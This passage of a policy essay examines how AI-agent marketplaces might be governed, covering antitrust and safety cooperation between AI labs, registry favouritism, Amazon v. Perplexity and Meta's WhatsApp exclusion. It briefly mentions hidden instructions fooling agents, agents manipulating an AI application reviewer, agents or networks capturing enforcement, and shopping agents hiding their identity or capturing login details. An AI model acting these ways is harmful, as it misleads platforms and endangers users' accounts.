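A regulator can visit four companies but not 4,000. Large owners also have assets to pay fines and judgments, while a tiny company may have none. Someone who mainly fears fraud might therefore prefer a concentrated market.

An owner with most of the market has more money to influence its regulator, and the regulator can't easily suspend one that everyone depends on. If one of forty independent parsers fails an inspection, buyers can use the others while its owner fixes the problem.

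Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market of many agents may be easier to govern than one very capable system, because overseers can watch what agents send each other but can't easily see what happens inside a single model. This is an advantage only if overseers can see the messages and payments and someone has the capacity to review them.

The two aims conflict less if the regulator focuses on the layers that are already concentrated. In the example, it could test the two base models thoroughly and let any number of owners compete to do the parsing. Testing the models wouldn't catch an owner that gives a sound model dishonest instructions, so the market would still need ratings and deposits.

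### Safety agreements between AI companies

Competition rules may also discourage AI companies from cooperating on safety. This matters for agent markets because nearly all agents depend on a few companies' models. If a hidden instruction fools agents on one model, a warning to the other developers could protect buyers and sellers whose agents use their models.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that competition pushes AI companies to neglect safety and that fear of antitrust action may stop them from cooperating, even if the fear is unfounded. He suggests the companies could test each other's models, share incident reports, pool computing power for safety work, or agree to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold.

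Antitrust law evidently hasn't prevented all cooperation on safety between AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot exercise, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share safety information.

An agreement to slow down is much riskier. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies in an essay to coordinate the pace of development so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

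The plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They say the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several AI companies described intense pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

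Public statements of support don't necessarily amount to an agreement, and the court would also have to decide whether any agreement was unlawful. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That decision was about who would be in the lawsuit and didn't establish that anyone had broken the law.

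Amodei's essay anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from new rivals. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) describes similar doubts among some lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

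Current and former officials mostly think that existing law leaves enough room for safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares this work with the information sharing covered by a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity, which said that companies could usually share technical information about threats without raising competition concerns. AI companies could probably share model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defences on the same basis. Talks about release dates, training budgets or the speed of progress are closer to what a cartel would discuss. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and that a law protecting joint research would protect it only partly.

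The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether coordinated slowdowns should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for rules that harmed competition. Another doubted that agencies could legally weigh a safety benefit against a loss of competition.

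So the objection is weak against sharing warnings about a dangerous flaw but strong against agreements to slow development. Guidance would only partly solve the second problem. It would clarify what the agencies intend to prosecute, and courts may find it persuasive, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing. One of the Chamber's experts preferred direct regulation, with government safety requirements for every company. Companies would then not need to agree on a pace among themselves, although small developers might struggle to afford the same tests as large ones.

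## Keeping the registries and platforms themselves in check

Suppose the operator of the registry where the firm found its parser checks who owns each agent, keeps the ratings and removes sellers that cheat. If the operator also owns one of the parsers, it could suspend a rival on a vague suspicion of fraud, take two months to check another rival's company papers, or put its own parser at the top of the search results.

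A registry that also sells its own parser would have good reason to favour it over rivals. If the registry charges sellers 5 per cent of their sales, it earns $50 when a rival sells $1,000 of parsing. If it diverts those orders to its own parser, which charges two cents a page and costs one cent a page to run, it earns $500. The extra $450 equals the fees on $9,000 of other sales, so the registry profits from the diversion unless it loses more than $9,000 of other sales as a result.

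The identity checks and ratings that let an operator reliably recognise and ban cheats also let it recognise and ban competitors just as reliably.

### Google DeepMind's warning about capture

Tomašev and colleagues propose one central directory where every agent registers its key. They also say that if an agent breaches trust, the market should quickly revoke its credentials, freeze its stake and flag its whole transaction history for investigation. An honest parser treated this way would lose its customers, stake and reputation on the same day.

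The framework needs some central enforcement, and the paper proposing it warns that whoever captured that enforcement could disable the safeguards, bypass them or use them as a weapon. Powerful people or companies might capture it, but so might a network of agents that had itself become generally capable. Capture by agents is much more speculative, though a registry that lets an AI system review applications already runs the risk that an applicant will manipulate that system.

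The paper calls for social and technical measures to keep those in charge accountable but doesn't specify any. Elsewhere it is more concrete, suggesting that several independent bodies should have the authority to investigate a market. It also mentions "regulatory markets", in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to enforce safety goals that the public sets.

Registries are one of several kinds of gatekeeper. According to an article on Mondaq, a shopping agent may have to get past merchants, marketplaces, payment networks and the operators of technical protocols. For example, OpenAI accepted product listings for shopping in ChatGPT only from approved partners, and it can ban sellers that violate its policies. Any of these gatekeepers can still turn away an agent that has a valid identity and clear permission to spend.

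### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over whether a shop can block a customer's agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The requests to Amazon come from the browser on the user's device, so they look like any other customer's.

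Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, the label software gives when it requests a web page. The label would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. According to a summary on Mondaq (2026), Amazon also alleged that the Assistant sent private account information to Perplexity's servers and that Perplexity ignored several demands to stop.

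Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. The federal law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. JOLT Digest explains that she distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorisation. Customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but she held that Amazon's decision to revoke its permission prevailed. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the injunction that month, before it took effect.

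On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't decide whose permission counts. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges considered the Assistant a tool used by the customer, whose browser contacted Amazon directly. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws narrowly. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminally liable for shopping with an agent.

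The court kept its ruling narrow. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Those terms are a contract with the shopper, so enforcing them may mean suing customers or closing their accounts, which few shops would want to do. A contract claim is more useful against a company that accepted the terms itself. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, which copied public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the anti-hacking law, but another court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a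 permanent injunction.

The ruling also depends on how Perplexity built its product. AgentCo, the provider in the earlier example, runs the investment firm's agent on its own servers and contacts the parser directly. If the parser's owner told AgentCo to stay away, a court might well decide that AgentCo was the one accessing the parser's computers.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems (petition quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

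Amazon then amended its complaint and now alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). By 1 December the trial judge had dismissed part of the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling therefore settles only a small part of the dispute.

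### Why an agent might hide its identity

In September 2026 Amazon also blocked Muse, a shopping agent made by Meta, and told shoppers that using an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026), Amazon objected that Meta hadn't said Muse would visit the store, that the agent didn't identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details.

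The last complaint is serious, since a thief who stole such a collection of passwords could order goods in thousands of names. But Amazon also tries to keep out agents that identify themselves. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages they may fetch, and in its file Amazon asks 99 named programs, including Google's shopping agent, to stay out of the entire store. The file had no rule for Muse because Meta had not published a robots.txt name for it.

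A platform may refuse an agent that identifies itself but admit one that passes for its user. If many platforms do this, developers will have good reason to avoid signed requests and the other identity systems that make agents accountable. Getting agents to identify themselves probably requires offering them something in return, such as a promise to exclude them only for stated reasons.

Amazon has commercial as well as security reasons for keeping agents out. It is developing its own agent, Buy for Me, which stands between shoppers and other companies' shops much as the Assistant stands between shoppers and Amazon. The Ninth Circuit didn't consider whether Amazon was protecting its own business, because the appeal concerned computer-access law rather than competition law.

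### Meta's exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp

Meta, which Amazon shut out, has also shut out rivals. In October 2025 it barred other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the WhatsApp Business API, the interface through which companies connect their software to Meta's messaging service. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained built into WhatsApp. Meta later let competitors back in for a fee. The European Commission's preliminary view was that the fee could exclude rivals in much the same way as the ban, according to Klotz and Rama, lawyers at the firm Steptoe.

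Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the exclusion in December 2025. The European Commission issued its own interim order on 9 June 2026, while its investigation continued. The order requires Meta to restore free access on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. If Meta doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or impose periodic payments of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

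To issue such an order, the Commission must find a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one before a full investigation, and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. On the first condition, the Commission considers Meta dominant in consumer messaging apps across the European Economic Area, partly because people don't like to leave an app that their contacts use. It thinks that withdrawing access Meta had already granted may be an unlawful refusal to supply. On the second, it feared that Meta would shut competitors out of a young market before a final decision could help them.

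The final decision will be harder to justify. Klotz and Rama say the case will depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants, and whether losing it eliminates effective competition. Meta has a reasonable argument on the first point, since ChatGPT and Claude became popular through their own apps and websites. A small, little-known assistant may need WhatsApp much more. Meta has said it will challenge the interim order in the EU's General Court.

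A registry could copy both of Meta's methods by banning a rival parser and then readmitting it at a price that leaves it no profit. The Commission's order came nearly eight months after Meta changed its terms, and many small parsers would go out of business if they lost most of their customers for that long. The remedy was also unusually simple, because the Commission could order Meta to restore its old terms. If a registry had never admitted a rival, an authority would have to work out fair terms from scratch.

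### What competition authorities found

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry into AI agents in January 2026 and published its opinion on 17 July. *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together accounted for more than 84 per cent of the worldwide agent sector as of May 2026. Even if the three were the same size, the concentration index would exceed 2,350. The figure covers companies that supply general agents such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so it doesn't show how concentrated a market for a specialised service such as parsing would be.

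The authority found that launching an agent is much easier than winning many users. A newcomer can rent another company's model, but Google builds Gemini into Android phones and Microsoft builds Copilot into its office software. People also become reluctant to switch once an agent has built up a history of their preferences.

The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, worries that agents will become gatekeepers. An agent shows its user only a few offers, so its developer can steer sales by choosing which to include, and may favour its own services or those of companies that pay. This power is still mostly potential, because shopping agents that complete a purchase weren't yet available in France in July, and AI agents sent French shopping sites less than 5 per cent of their traffic. That share could rise to between 20 and 25 per cent by 2030, according to the authority's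 English summary, *AI agents*.

The opinion makes six recommendations, none of them binding:

- Governments should enforce existing law fully, try guidelines before legislation, and make any new law at EU level.
- Competition authorities should watch big technology companies' stakes in rival agent developers, whether users can replace a default agent, and how agents rank what they recommend.
- Agent developers should have fair access to the channels they need to reach customers. The European Commission should consider bringing marketplaces for AI models under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on large platforms.
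- Public authorities should help users compare agents and make informed choices.
- Companies should let outside agents work with their services and let users change agents without losing much data.
- Standards for agent shopping should come from an open process that no dominant company controls.

The last recommendation applies most directly to registries, because a company that writes the identity standard could require a certificate that only its own service issues. The authority wants these standards to be as open as security and reliability allow, but it doesn't say how open that is.

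British regulators have been more tentative. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published on 31 March by the DRCF, a forum of four regulators, warns of "winner takes most" outcomes but says that agents could also create new markets. It suggests that new standards for moving data between agents could make customers less dependent on one supplier. The paper isn't a statement of policy, but it notes that the Competition and Markets Authority can designate a large technology company as having strategic market status and then intervene against practices that exclude rivals. That power could apply to a dominant registry. The authority's report of 9 March, on agents and consumers, covers how people use agents now and how they may be affected later.

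### Competing registries and portable records

The simplest protection against an unfair registry is competition from other registries, because a parser that loses its listing for no good reason can move to one of them. However, a parser removed for inventing revenue figures can do the same.

Registries could agree to enforce each other's bans, but this would also spread their mistakes. Suppose ten registries each wrongly ban 1 per cent of honest sellers a year, and their errors are independent. If every registry copies every ban, an honest seller listed on all ten has a 9.6 per cent chance of losing access to the whole market within a year. If the others wait until two registries have separately banned the seller, the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. A cheat could then defraud customers on two registries before the rest shut it out. Waiting for a second ban would also protect honest sellers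 less if all the registries screened sellers with the same AI model, because their errors would no longer be independent.

It is safer for registries to share signed evidence, such as false figures or a customer's complaint, and let each one reach its own decision. This takes longer and costs more. It also works only if each owner has the same label on every registry, which would make honest owners easier to track.

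Competition may also lower standards. A registry that earns a fee from each seller can attract more of them by checking less. Tomašev and colleagues worry about a similar race to the bottom among agents, since an agent that skips safety checks is cheaper to run. Licensing registries and requiring minimum checks would limit this, although whoever issues the licences then becomes another gatekeeper. Buyers and sellers may still gather on the largest registry because they can find each other there.

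Portable ratings would let a seller keep its record when it changes registries, but they can also hide fraud. If the seller chooses which signed ratings to show, it will leave out the complaints. The old registry could instead sign a single summary that includes the number of sales, the average rating, all proven frauds and any open investigations. The seller couldn't remove a complaint from the summary without invalidating the signature.

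The old registry could use the summary to obstruct a seller that wants to leave, by delaying it or adding a vague warning. A deadline would help with delays, and the rules could allow only complaints that come with evidence. The new registry would also have to check for later updates, because a dishonest seller could request its summary just before its victims noticed the fraud.

### Published rules, reasons and appeals

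If a registry publishes its entry rules, a rejected parser can show that it met them, and an authority can check whether the operator's own parser met them. But publishing rules can also help cheats avoid punishment. If a registry says it suspends sellers after three proven frauds in 100 orders, a careful cheat can commit two in every 100 for years.

Hidden triggers, which Tomašev and colleagues recommend for monitoring, have the opposite drawback, because an excluded seller can't tell whether the operator treated it fairly. A registry could publish what counts as misconduct, what evidence it needs and what the penalties are, while keeping its detection methods secret. An outside auditor could inspect the methods and check whether they flag the operator's own agents as readily as its rivals'. Cheats would learn little from this, but sellers would have to trust the auditor.

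A suspended seller also needs to be told why and to be able to appeal to someone who doesn't work for the registry. The main risk is that a cheat will keep stealing if it can trade during the appeal. If each period in the earlier deposit example is a day, customers entrust the seller with $1,000 a day, of which it could steal half, and it earns $50 a day from honest work. Over a ten-day appeal, a cheat that keeps trading can steal $5,000, while an honest seller that has to stop loses $500. Suspending sellers immediately therefore does less harm on average than waiting for the appeal if more than one in eleven of them is a cheat.

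That calculation assumes that the registry acts in good faith. An operator that wants to hurt a competitor can suspend it during the busiest week of the year and still benefit, even if it later loses the appeal. Making the registry compensate sellers it has wrongly suspended would discourage this, but it would also make an honest registry slower to act against a probable cheat. As a compromise, the registry could owe compensation only when it had no reasonable evidence for the suspension.

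One compromise is to let the accused seller keep trading during its appeal while an escrow service holds its payments, so that customers can get refunds if the seller loses.

Detailed reasons for a decision can teach cheats how they were caught. If the parser's owner learns that the registry noticed 40 reviewers with the same funder, it will use a different funder for each one next time. The registry could tell the owner which reviews it suspects are false, but explain how it found them only to the appeal body. Appeals also need a small fee, refunded to sellers that win, because otherwise an owner with a thousand banned agents could appeal every ban and delay everyone else's appeals.

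### Separating the registry from trading

The rules so far are meant to stop an operator from acting on its interest in favouring its own parser. Separation removes that interest by forbidding the company that runs the registry from owning any seller listed there. The operator no longer gains $450 by diverting orders, and an auditor no longer has to detect subtle favouritism in the search results.

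The operator may then know less about fraud. A company that runs a marketplace, handles its payments and sells there can see refunds, failed deliveries and sudden changes in orders. A registry that only keeps names and ratings depends on what others report, so it might not learn of an invented revenue figure until weeks later. The rule could allow the registry to run payments and handle disputes as long as it doesn't sell. That would preserve most of the information, but it would also give one company a lot of private business data.

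A separate registry funded by a percentage of sales may hesitate to ban a large parser that brings in a tenth of its income. A flat fee for each seller would reduce that problem but take a larger share of small sellers' income. The owner of a large parser could also secretly pay the registry for better treatment, or control it through another company, so an authority would still have to check who owns the registry and where its income comes from.

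Full separation seems excessive for a small registry whose sellers can easily go elsewhere, since running both businesses may be the only way it can afford to check for fraud. The case for separation is much stronger for a registry that most buyers use, because a seller it excludes has no comparable alternative.
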